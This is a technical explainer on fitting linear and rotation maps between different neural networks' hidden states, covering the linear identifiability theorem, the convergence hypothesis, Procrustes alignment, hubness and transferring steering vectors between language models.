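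Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used this combination to predict brain recordings from language models' hidden states. They fitted a ridge map, took the SVD of its predictions, and used the leading directions to select a k-dimensional subspace of the source space. They then fitted a new ridge map from that subspace alone and increased k until the held-out predictions came within 1% of their best. For recordings of people listening to a podcast, this took 20 dimensions on average, whereas keeping the strongest source directions generally took hundreds. The low-rank maps often predicted better than ridge on the full states, which suggests that the remaining directions mostly added noise.

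Two language models probably share far more than 20 dimensions, since brain recordings are noisy and capture only part of what a listener processes. But the experiment shows that the variance of a source direction may be only weakly related to how useful it is for prediction.

Predicting the target's variance well may not be enough either. Csiszárik and colleagues joined image classifiers with maps of rank 4, 8 and 16. At each rank, a map trained to reproduce the second network's outputs gave higher accuracy than the least-squares map of the same rank. Some target directions with little variance evidently mattered a lot for classification.

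### Target coordinates with large variance

The loss sums squared error over all target coordinates, so coordinates with large variance can dominate it. If one coordinate has variance 10,000 and another has variance 1, explaining 1% of the first coordinate's variance lowers the loss 100 times as much as predicting the second coordinate perfectly.

This has no effect on plain least squares, which fits a separate regression for each target coordinate, or on ridge at a fixed λ, where multiplying a target coordinate by 10 just multiplies its column of W by 10. It matters when we choose one λ for the whole map, because the held-out error mostly reflects the largest coordinates. An overall R² also mostly reflects them, so it can be high even when the map predicts little else. A rank limit favors the largest coordinates too. In the example above, suppose the source can explain 1% of the first coordinate's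 variance and all of the second's, from unrelated source directions. A map of rank 1 will use its only direction to predict the first.

Dividing each target coordinate by its standard deviation makes the coordinates count equally in the loss. The rank-1 map would then fit the second coordinate. After fitting, we multiply the predictions by the standard deviations to return to the target model's scale. But coordinates that are mostly noise now count as much as the others, so the rescaled loss isn't necessarily closer to what matters for the target model's behaviour.

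Rescaling the source coordinates changes which directions ridge shrinks and which truncation removes, because both methods depend on the singular values of X.

### Whitening, and the SEMASIA comparison

Whitening goes further than rescaling each coordinate. It makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives the states variance 1 in every direction. If C is the covariance matrix of the states, we can factor it as C = LLᵀ with L triangular, and replace each centred state x by xL⁻ᵀ, where L⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Lᵀ.

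Pandolfo and colleagues whiten both sets of states and fit a least-squares map between them. They truncate this map to rank k with an SVD, then reverse the whitening on the target side to get predictions in the original coordinates. Without truncation, whitening would not change the predictions, because an invertible change of coordinates on either side cancels out.

Whether the states are whitened determines which directions truncation keeps. After whitening, the singular values of the map are the canonical correlations between the two models, which some researchers also use to match layers. Truncation then keeps the k most strongly correlated pairs of directions, even if they have little variance. Reduced-rank regression on the unwhitened states instead keeps the directions with the largest predicted variance in the target.

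They compared their linear map with two alternatives on five pairs of vision models, using images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One alternative used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), and the other matched averages of clusters of similar images. The linear map had a lower reconstruction error than both at every rank. A classifier trained on the target model's own states was also more accurate on states from the linear map than on states from the alternatives. The gap was largest at low ranks, where the alternatives became much worse.

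Both methods select the same k pairs of directions, apart from small numerical differences, so the linear map's advantage over CCA must come from how it rebuilds the target state. The linear map multiplies each component by its correlation, which shrinks the poorly predicted ones, and then uses the target's covariance to fill in the rest of the state. The CCA version skips the multiplication and returns the smallest target state with the required components, which at low ranks can be far from anything the target model produces.

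Pandolfo and colleagues did not include reduced-rank regression on the original states, which would have been a stronger baseline for reconstruction because it has the lowest possible squared error on the fitting data at each rank. Their results also come from the layer just before the classifier in vision models, where the states may have a simpler structure than in the middle of a language model.

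Whitening the source also stops ridge from shrinking weak directions more than strong ones, because all the singular values become equal and the penalty multiplies the whole map by a single number. Pandolfo and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to the variances before whitening, but this protects only against directions whose variance is around that size or smaller. To keep ridge's protection, we can fit ridge on the original source states and whiten only the target.

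## Why should two separately trained models be related by a linear map?

There is no general guarantee that two models' hidden states are linearly related. The closest thing to a guarantee is a theorem about the final hidden state, which applies only if the two models give exactly the same output probabilities. For earlier layers, the evidence for a linear map is mostly experimental.

### The linear identifiability theorem

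The output head stores a vector g(y) for each token y. The token's score is the dot product of this vector with the final hidden state h(x), where x is the text so far. The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two models of this form give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map converts one model's final states into the other's. They call this property linear identifiability.

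The proof is short. Pick a reference token y₀ and subtract its log-probability from that of another token y. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = h(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

Models A and B agree on the left side, so they must also agree on the right:

h_A(x)·[g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)] = h_B(x)·[g_B(y) − g_B(y₀)]

Suppose both models have width d. Choose d tokens other than y₀ and stack their difference vectors as the columns of two d by d matrices, G_A and G_B. The d equations become h_A(x)G_A = h_B(x)G_B. If G_B has an inverse, then

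h_B(x) = h_A(x)W, with W = G_A G_B⁻¹

W depends only on the two output heads, so it is the same for every text. It is invertible if G_A is. If the heads also add a constant to each token's score, the same steps give an affine map.

For example, two models of width 2 could each have three tokens, with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A and (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) in model B. With the first token as the reference, G_A is the identity and G_B has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), so W has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). If model A's state is (2, 4), model B's must be (1, 3). Both states give the scores 0, 2 and 4, and therefore the same probabilities of about 2%, 12% and 87%.

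### What the theorem assumes and where it stops

The theorem requires both models to use a linear output head and to assign the same probability to every token after every text. They don't otherwise have to match, so a transformer and a giant lookup table could satisfy it. Gorbett and Jana describe the theorem as requiring the same architecture, training objective and data, but these only make equal outputs more likely.

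The matrices G_A and G_B must also be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 tokens, with difference vectors that span all d dimensions. Language models have enough tokens. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most 1,600.

The theorem covers only the vector that the output head multiplies, which is the final state after the last normalisation step. Later layers can undo any invertible transformation of an earlier state, including a nonlinear one. Suppose model B stores the cube of one of model A's coordinates halfway through, and its next block takes the cube root. The two models' outputs are identical, but no linear map converts that coordinate exactly. Finding conditions under which equal outputs determine the intermediate states is still an open problem, according to *When Does Closeness in Distribution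 Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025).

Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four GPT-2 models at the last layer and three earlier layers, on about 2,000 sentences. The states were much more strongly correlated between models at the last layer than at the earlier ones, as we would expect from the theorem. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because they have different widths and don't give the same probabilities.

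*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* offers an explanation that could also work for middle layers. The paper supposes that models with the same tokenizer and training data learn the same features, and that each model's state is a linear projection of a vector in a shared feature space. If u is the shared vector for a text, the source state is uP_A and the target state is uP_B, leaving out constants, and the proposed map is W = P_A⁺P_B. This map is exact only if the source projection keeps everything about u that the target state depends on. The paper assumes that the shared space is larger than either model's, so the map will generally be approximate. The explanation also assumes that both models activate each feature with the same strength.

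Different vocabularies are another obstacle, because the proof compares the probabilities of the same tokens. The proof would still work if the models shared d + 1 suitable tokens and gave them the same relative probabilities. But if one tokenizer splits "purred" into "pur" and "red" and the other keeps it whole, the two models will give "pur" very different probabilities. In Gorbett and Jana's tests on 34 model pairs, the token agreement rate correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the text that one model generated through another's output head.

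If the widths differ, exact agreement is usually impossible. For a model of width d, a table of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), with a row for each text x and a column for each token y, has rank at most d, because every entry is a dot product of two vectors of length d. If a model of width 4,096 satisfies the diversity condition, its table has rank 4,096, and no model of width 2,880 can reproduce it.

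A narrower model can match a wider one only if some of the wider model's dimensions don't affect its output. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extend the theorem to this case. They project each model's final states onto the subspace that determines its probabilities. The two subspaces have the same dimension, which is at most the smaller width, and an invertible linear map relates the projected states. The components outside these subspaces can vary in any way. For example, if all the token difference vectors of a model of width 3 lie in a plane, the component of its state perpendicular to that plane doesn't affect the output and need not be linearly related to the other model's state.

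### When the probabilities are only close

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Researchers often measure the gap with the KL divergence, which averages log p_A(y | x) − log p_B(y | x) over tokens y, weighted by model A's probabilities, and then over texts x. Training a language model on next-token prediction minimises its KL divergence from the distribution of the training data.

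Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that their states are nearly linearly related. They construct two models whose states form clusters, one for each most likely token, but arrange the clusters in a different order. In both models, each state is closest in direction to the vector of its cluster's token, so both models favour the same token. Lengthening all the token vectors pushes the probability of that token towards 1, so the models' disagreement about the other tokens adds little to the KL divergence. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The states did not change, and their mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 would mean an exact linear relationship.

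Something similar happened with two image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other it lay between those for cars and horses. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This example shows less than the theorem does, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was not small (about 1.1). The states also had only two dimensions for ten classes, which left little room to arrange the clusters consistently.

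A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the scores themselves, after shifting each model's scores to average zero over the tokens. Let D² be the squared difference between the two models' scores, summed over tokens and averaged over texts. For two models of width d, they prove that

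mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ)

where μ is the variance of one model's scores along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. Unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones in D², so reordering the clusters would make it large. The guarantee is weak when μ is small, much as a least-squares map is unreliable along weak source directions.

A small KL divergence also bounds D², but the bound is too loose to be useful. If no token has a probability below τ, D² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For τ equal to one in a billion, that factor is about 1.7 trillion.

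They also tested the difference by training student networks to imitate a teacher network that classified images of birds. A linear classifier could predict attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's final state. The table shows the results for a width of 10.

| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
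| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Students trained on scores | 92% | 72–75% | 0.99 |

A guess at the attribute would be right about 3% of the time. The student trained on KL divergence therefore matched the teacher at its main task, but almost none of the attributes could be read linearly from its states. Nobody has yet shown whether the same happens with large language models, which have far more dimensions and tokens.

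So the theory does not explain why separately trained language models should be close to linearly related, even at the last layer. Other aspects of training may make them more so. Roeder and colleagues found that similarity between image networks rose with the amount of training data and with network size, and Nielsen and colleagues found in 2025 that similarity also rose with network width on artificial data.

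### The convergence hypothesis

The empirical argument is that models become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data or objective. It suggests that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

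Huh and colleagues measured similarity by nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the k closest other inputs in each model's space and calculated the share of these neighbours that the two models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks agreed more with each other than weaker models did. On captions and images from Wikipedia, better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours and about 1,000 pairs, randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance, though most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

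Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one caption, with no information lost, and models learn to tell which observations occur close together in time. The dot product of two states then depends only on how often the corresponding events occur together, apart from a constant. An image model and a text model would have the same dot products after centring, so their states would differ only by a rotation or reflection. Real captions leave out much of what is in an image, and Huh and colleagues found higher agreement between the models when captions were more detailed.

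If two models agree about which inputs are neighbours, that is only indirect evidence for a linear map between them. Stretching one direction by a factor of 100 changes which points are close together, but a matrix can undo it exactly. Conversely, a gently curved map can preserve most neighbours without being linear.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. When the number of inputs stays the same, many similarity scores rise with model width even for unrelated states. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck.

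To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that captions and images no longer matched, and reran the whole analysis after each shuffle. They then set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images and captions. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's performance.

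| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (error after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They regard this as refining the original hypothesis, since a shared geometry would imply shared neighbours but not the reverse. The result is discouraging for linear maps, because Procrustes distance is the measure in the table most like a fitted map. But the result is about how the similarity between image and text models changes with model performance, so two language models reading the same text could still have closely related states.

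*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations have similar structure, but says the Platonic interpretation, in which they converge on a single reality, is unmotivated. Huh and colleagues define reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper argues that representations cannot converge to such a distribution because it is not itself a representation. This objection doesn't affect whether a linear map fits well.

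### What the widths force

Even if two models learned the same things, their widths would limit how well a linear map fits. A map from a narrower model of width d_A reaches at most d_A dimensions of the target space. The target's top d_A principal components capture as much of its variance as any d_A directions can, so their share of the total variance is an upper limit on R².

This limit often still allows a map to explain most of the variance. In Li and Subramani's sample from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 2,051 components held 90% of the variance, so a source of that width could explain up to 90% of it. Sadeghi and Becker's models were all much wider than that, so width can't be the main reason their maps into Llama fell short. A steering vector from a narrow model can't reach the missing directions, which may still matter because a direction with little variance can have a large effect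 on the output.

A map from a wider model to a narrower one has to discard some dimensions, and a steering vector that lies entirely in those dimensions disappears. If the discarded dimensions are unrelated to the vector, a map from width 4,096 to width 2,880 removes about 30% of the vector's squared length on average, before any stretching.

Losing information by mapping into a narrower model sometimes does little harm. Gorbett and Jana mapped the final states of Qwen2.5-7B, which have a width of 3,584, into those of Gemma3-270M, which have a width of 640. Qwen answered 68% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly through Gemma's output head, compared with 70% through its own. Choosing among four letters requires very few directions, so this result doesn't show that the other information survived.

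The map fitted in one direction is generally not the inverse of the map fitted in the other. With plain least squares, sending a state to the other model and back multiplies each canonical component by its squared correlation. A component with a correlation of 0.7 comes back at 49% of its original size, even if the models have equal widths.

### A good map does not show that two models compute in the same way

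Two models can be related by a good linear map even if they work differently, although researchers sometimes treat such a map as evidence that they work alike. The identifiability theorem shows that equal outputs are enough to make the final states linearly related, regardless of how each model computes its outputs. Gorbett and Jana therefore interpret their results at the last layers as compatibility between output spaces, not as evidence of shared reasoning. In the experiment above, Gemma3-270M's output head could decode Qwen's answers even though Gemma3-270M itself answered only 22% of the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing.

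A good map at a middle layer shows that the target's state can be predicted linearly from the source's. Both models process the same text, so the map may fit only because both states encode the same facts about it. Suppose one model detects French by its accented letters and another by common words such as "le" and "est". Both may have a direction for French, and a matrix could convert one into the other almost perfectly on ordinary text. But an English sentence full of accented names would activate the French direction only in the first model.

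*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection to the convergence hypothesis. If a state occurs with two different things, correlation alone cannot determine whether it represents one in particular or either one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Least squares has the same limitation because it uses only the means and covariances of the states. If every legal text in the sample is also formal, the map cannot distinguish a direction for law from one for formality.

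A poor linear fit also doesn't imply that two models compute different things. In the earlier example, the two models do almost the same computation, but a linear map fits the cubed coordinate badly.

Measuring how changes to a hidden state affect the output gives better evidence about computation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* calculates, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. It then compares how the directions for 1,456 words are arranged in 207 pairs of language models from different families. Similarity rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The vectors in the output heads alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement may come from the heads. Similarity also stopped rising above about 1 billion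 parameters, which doesn't fit steady convergence with size. Because the directions are averages over contexts, two models could score highly and still process a particular text very differently.

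## Should the map be restricted to a rotation?

Even when two models give identical outputs, theory guarantees only that some invertible matrix relates their final states, and that matrix may stretch some directions and shrink others. Many researchers nevertheless allow the map only to rotate or reflect. The best-fitting map of this kind, the orthogonal Procrustes map, also has a closed form based on an SVD. The restriction makes the map much less sensitive to noise, but it rules out any stretching needed to match the two models' states.

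### The Procrustes solution

Suppose both models have the same width, and let Q be a square matrix with QᵀQ = I. Multiplying out the squared error gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2⟨XQ, Y⟩

because rotating the source states doesn't change their size. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q maximises ⟨XQ, Y⟩, which equals ⟨Q, XᵀY⟩. Now take the SVD of XᵀY, writing it as UΣVᵀ with singular values s_i. (These U and V differ from the ones in the SVD of X.) The quantity to maximise becomes

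Σ s_i (u_iᵀQv_i)

Since Q preserves lengths, each u_iᵀQv_i is at most 1. All of them reach 1 when Q turns every u_i into the matching v_i, so the solution is

Q = UVᵀ

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, credit this formula to Peter Schönemann, who published it in 1966.

The pseudo-inverse uses the SVD of X alone and divides by its singular values. Procrustes uses the SVD of XᵀY and discards the singular values, so it never divides by a small number.

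In the earlier worked example, XᵀY has the rows (9, 1) and (9, −1). Its singular values are 9√2 and √2, and Q has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The least-squares map is Q multiplied by √2, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both maps send each vector in the same direction, but the least-squares map also makes it 41% longer, which a rotation can't do.

A single scale factor c would fix this. The best c is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by ‖X‖², which here is 10√2/10 = √2. Adding c doesn't change Q. The scale factor matters most for pairs such as the Llama and Gemma models mentioned earlier, whose typical norms differ by a factor of thousands. Researchers who rescale every steering vector to suit the target model don't need c.

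### Unequal widths

If the widths differ, XᵀY is rectangular, and its number of non-zero singular values is at most the smaller width. The formula UVᵀ still works if we keep only the columns of U and V for these values. The map then preserves lengths and angles within the span of the kept columns of U and sends every vector perpendicular to that span to zero.

A map from a narrow model to a wide one can preserve every source direction. A map from a wide model to a narrow one must drop some, so ‖XQ‖² depends on which ones it drops, and UVᵀ no longer exactly minimises the squared error. UVᵀ instead solves the slightly different problem of padding the target states with zeros to the source's width and fitting a full rotation.

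With n centred pairs, XᵀY also has at most n − 1 non-zero singular values. A full SVD routine still returns a complete U and V, filling in the remaining directions arbitrarily. The product UVᵀ then maps directions absent from the data to arbitrary directions without shrinking them, so dropping those directions is safer.

### Less room to overfit

Restricting the map to a rotation limits overfitting mainly because a rotation can't change the distances between states. With fewer pairs than dimensions, an unrestricted matrix can fit even shuffled targets perfectly, but a rotation can do so only if the dot products among the source states already equal those among the target states. A rotation also has half as many free parameters, about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions, but that reduction alone wouldn't help much.

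Restricting the map to a rotation still leaves some overfitting. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow fitted rotations between pairs of language models on 6,000 words and scored the fit on a scale where 1 is an exact rotation. The average score was 0.77 when the words were matched correctly and 0.40 when the matching was shuffled.

A rotation can also be wrong along weak directions. If a singular value of XᵀY is small, the data provide little evidence about where the corresponding direction should go, but the rotation still maps it at full length, whereas ridge would shrink it. Dropping the pairs u_i and v_i with the smallest singular values limits this problem.

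A rotation Q is also easy to reverse, because its inverse is Qᵀ and needs no second fit. Conneau and colleagues point out that an orthogonal matrix preserves dot products and distances, so words that were close together remain close after the mapping.

### The consistency argument

*Offline Bilingual Word Vectors, Orthogonal Transformations and the Inverted Softmax* (Smith, Turban and colleagues, 2017) argues that a self-consistent map has to be orthogonal. Suppose W maps English word vectors to Italian ones and R maps Italian vectors back to English. We can measure the similarity of an English vector x and an Italian vector y in Italian space, as the dot product of xW and y, or in English space, as the dot product of x and yR. The two similarities are equal for all pairs of words only if R = Wᵀ. If mapping a vector to Italian and back should also return the original vector, then xWWᵀ = x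 for every x, so WWᵀ = I.

Smith and colleagues call this a proof, but the conclusion depends on what they require of the map. If one space is a stretched copy of the other, the correct W meets the round-trip requirement with R = W⁻¹ but fails the similarity requirement. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer rotations when dot products matter, but it doesn't prove that the two spaces differ by a rotation.

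Their experiments favour the rotation more clearly. The table shows how often the nearest neighbour of a mapped vector was the correct translation. The sentence vectors are normalised sums of word vectors, and each search covered 200,000 candidate sentences.

| Task | Pairs used for the fit | Least squares | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words to Italian | 5,000 words | 34% | 37% |
| Italian words to English | 5,000 words | 25% | 32% |
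| English sentences to Italian | 300,000 sentences | 17% | 43% |
| Italian sentences to English | 300,000 sentences | 21% | 66% |

They also replaced the dictionary with 47,074 strings that occur in both languages, such as "London" and "DNA", many of which are probably poor translations. English-to-Italian accuracy fell to 1% with least squares, but their full method reached 40%. The full method also drops weak directions and uses a better search rule, so the difference isn't due to the rotation alone.

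Least squares probably did so badly with 47,074 pairs because some of the pairs were wrong. Wrong pairs weaken the measured relationship between the two spaces, which makes the least-squares predictions shrink. Overfitting can't explain the result, because the vectors had only 300 dimensions.

### Shrunken predictions and hubs

Least-squares predictions vary less than the real targets. Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni (2015), in *Hubness and Pollution*, explain that each column of true values is the sum of the predicted column and an error at right angles to it, so the predicted column can't be longer than the true one. When the data are centred, a column's length determines its variance. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, prove a similar bound for ridge regression, so lowering the penalty to zero doesn't remove the shrinkage.

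Shrinkage can cause errors when we look for the target nearest to a prediction. Suppose the correct answers to two queries are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a third candidate lies at (1, 1). If the map shrinks its predictions by half, they land at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each is 2 away from its correct answer but only about 1.4 from (1, 1), so both queries return the wrong point.

A hub is a point that is the nearest neighbour of many unrelated queries. Shigeto and colleagues explain why hubs tend to lie near the centre. If the queries x average to zero, the average squared distance from a query to a candidate y is the average of ‖x‖², plus ‖y‖². Candidates with small norms are therefore closer on average. The smaller the queries' norms, the more this advantage matters compared with each query's direction.

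Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect on 1,500 English words mapped into a space of 200,000 Italian words. They listed the 20 nearest neighbours of each mapped vector and, for comparison, of each true Italian vector. One word appeared in 50 of the lists for vectors mapped by ridge regression, while no word appeared in more than about 15 of the lists for the true vectors. Words that appeared in more than five lists made up 19.6% of the top answers after mapping, compared with 0.6% for the true vectors. When they trained the map to rank the correct word above others instead of minimising squared error, the share fell to 9.8% and accuracy rose from 30% to 38%.

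Shigeto and colleagues kept ridge regression but reversed its direction, mapping the candidates into the source space so that the candidates shrink instead of the queries. Accuracy rose from 14% to 88% on artificial data, and from under 1% to 32% on Czech words and their English translations. They ranked candidates by ordinary distance, which makes shrinkage especially harmful. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect cosine similarity, but least squares shrinks poorly predicted directions more than others, which also changes the angles.

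A rotation avoids the shrinkage, but some hubs remain because high-dimensional spaces contain hubs even without a fitted map. Conneau and colleagues therefore combined their rotation with a corrected similarity measure that gives lower scores to candidates close to many queries.

The shrinkage is useful if the aim is to predict the target state as accurately as possible. Suppose every source direction and its matching target direction have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Least squares multiplies each component by ρ and leaves a squared error of 1 − ρ², while the rotation leaves 2 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.7, the held-out R² would be 0.49 for least squares and 0.40 for the rotation. With ρ = 0.4, the values would be 0.16 and −0.20. A rotation can therefore have a negative R² and still be better at finding the right neighbour.

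### Steering with rotated vectors

Neither R² nor retrieval measures how well a mapped vector steers a model. Murphy and Brostow tested steering directly in November 2026, with 17 language models from five families and 56 ordered cross-family pairs. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them.

Their maps connect output-sensitivity vectors rather than hidden states. These vectors are the directions from the previous section that most increase a model's tendency to produce a given word. The two kinds of vector change differently when we change a model's coordinates. If we multiply the hidden states by an invertible matrix M and adjust the later layers to compensate, the sensitivity vectors get multiplied by the inverse transpose of M, which equals M only if M is orthogonal. An unrestricted map fitted on sensitivity vectors therefore can't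 simply replace one fitted on hidden states.

To test a map, they added the mapped vector for a word to the receiving model's hidden states and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. Steering towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They then compared these changes with those produced by the receiving model's own vector for the same word. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two sets of changes, where 1 means the words are in the same order in both.

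| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after rescaling by each model's covariance | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The plain rotation achieved about 92% of ridge's correlation, while a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs scored no higher than zero. For directions taken from hidden states, the rotation scored 0.81 and ridge 0.89, a similar ratio. These directions were averages over many snippets ending in the same word, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a rotation converts the state of a single token.

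Ridge did better than the rotation only on the side effects. In the middle layers, the rotated vector made the intended word the most likely of 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for ridge and 98.2% for the receiver's own vector. In late layers, the rotation matched or beat ridge on this measure in 49 of the 56 pairs.

Murphy and Brostow also tested a rotation of hidden states on behaviour it was not fitted to. They computed vectors for seven character traits in four instruction-tuned models, then mapped the vectors between models with a rotation fitted only on single words. The mapped vectors shifted every testable trait in the right direction, and their effect averaged 57% of that of the receiving model's own vectors (95% interval 38 to 78%).

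The results for images were more mixed. Vectors rotated from language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, made it name a different object in a photograph 87% of the time. Vectors mapped by ridge did so 84% of the time, with each method using the strength that worked best for it on other objects. When both used the strength that worked best for ridge, ridge led by 85% to 72%. Between language models and image classifiers trained without any text, the rotation had about 85% of ridge's effect, but ridge had only about a quarter of the effect of the receiver's own vectors.

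### What ridge adds to the rotation

Ridge might do better because of a few outlier directions or because the models' variances differ along many directions. Removing the ten strongest directions from each model made the rotation slightly worse, so outliers don't explain the gap. Whitening explained most of it. Murphy and Brostow whitened each model's vectors, fitted a rotation between the whitened sets, and then restored the target's covariance:

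W = C_A^(−1/2) Q C_B^(1/2)

Here C_A and C_B are the two models' covariance matrices. Each is computed from one model alone, so only Q uses the pairing. Each covariance was also blended with one that has equal variance in every direction, which keeps the inverse square root from greatly amplifying directions with little variance. This map closed 0.06 of the 0.07 gap in the middle layers and 0.05 of the 0.06 gap in the late layers.

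They conclude that ridge's gain comes from rescaling each model's own axes and not from shear, a distortion that changes the angles between axes. The test doesn't fully support this, because we would also expect a good result if the models differed by a general linear map. If Y = XW held exactly for any invertible W, including one with a lot of shear, the covariances would satisfy C_B = WᵀC_AW. Whitening both sides without the blending and then fitting a rotation would recover W perfectly.

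### What normalisation layers can and cannot explain

Restricting the map to a rotation makes sense only if the angles between hidden states within each model are meaningful. They would be arbitrary if an engineer could stretch a model's hidden states and adjust its weights without changing its output, but Murphy and Brostow prove that RMSNorm makes this impossible.

RMSNorm divides each state by its length, up to a constant. Suppose we multiply every state by M before normalising, and a matrix T applied after normalising the original states must have the same effect. Then hM/‖hM‖ must equal hT/‖h‖ for every state h. Multiplying by the inverse of M shows that TM⁻¹ only rescales each h. A matrix that rescales every vector must rescale them all by the same number. So ‖hM‖ is a fixed multiple of ‖h‖, which makes M a rotation or reflection times a constant. LayerNorm also allows a shift along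 the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but this doesn't affect the sensitivity vectors.

This fixes the angles within one model but doesn't determine whether a second model has the same angles. Two sets of vectors differ by only a rotation and a common scale exactly when all their pairwise dot products agree up to that scale. For sensitivity vectors, this means the two models must have matching side effects when steered, and they match only roughly. When two models from different families each used their own hidden-state directions, their side effects had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.68, compared with around 0.45 to 0.5 for sensitivity vectors.

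Murphy and Brostow also trained image classifiers with an elementwise function in place of normalisation layers. Relative to ridge, the rotation did at least as well in these classifiers as in those with LayerNorm. However, the only coordinate changes that this function allows are also orthogonal up to scale, so the experiment can't distinguish between the explanations. Murphy and Brostow suggest, but did not test, that models may end up with similar angles because they learn the same relations between concepts.

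### Atlas-Alignment

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) found a much larger advantage for rotations. They fitted maps from the roughly 16,000 labelled features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B to the hidden states of other models. They fitted these maps on 500,000 sentences, keeping the largest value of each coordinate over a sentence. They then combined features for ten concepts, such as gardening or video games, and used the mapped vectors to steer the other models.

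A language model judged whether the generated texts expressed the concept. In the table, 0 means no improvement over unsteered text, and 100 means every text expressed the concept. The covariance map is XᵀY for centred data. The ridge map approaches the same matrix, up to scale, as its penalty grows.

| Steered model | Random direction | Least squares | Covariance | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
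| GPT-2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five layers at once | 1.6 | 7.2 | 36.1 | 85.1 |

In a separate test, Puri and colleagues compared the rotated vectors with vectors computed directly in Llama from examples of each concept. The rotated vectors scored an average of 32 over five layers, and Llama's own vectors scored 38. Vectors mapped by least squares scored about 5, close to the 2.5 for random directions.

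The regression in these tests had no ridge penalty, and adding data made it worse. In a test of finding the Llama feature that matched a concept, where 1 is a perfect score, least squares and the rotation both scored 0.85 with 10,000 sentences. With 500,000, least squares fell to 0.03 while the rotation rose to 0.97. A possible reason is that many autoencoder features are active in very few sentences. A feature that never appears doesn't affect the pseudo-inverse, but a larger sample contains more features that appear only a few times, and each can add a tiny singular value that least squares then divides by. The results for the covariance map fit this explanation, since it doesn't divide by singular values, like the rotation, and it did far better than least squares in Llama. It slightly beat the rotation at layer 12.

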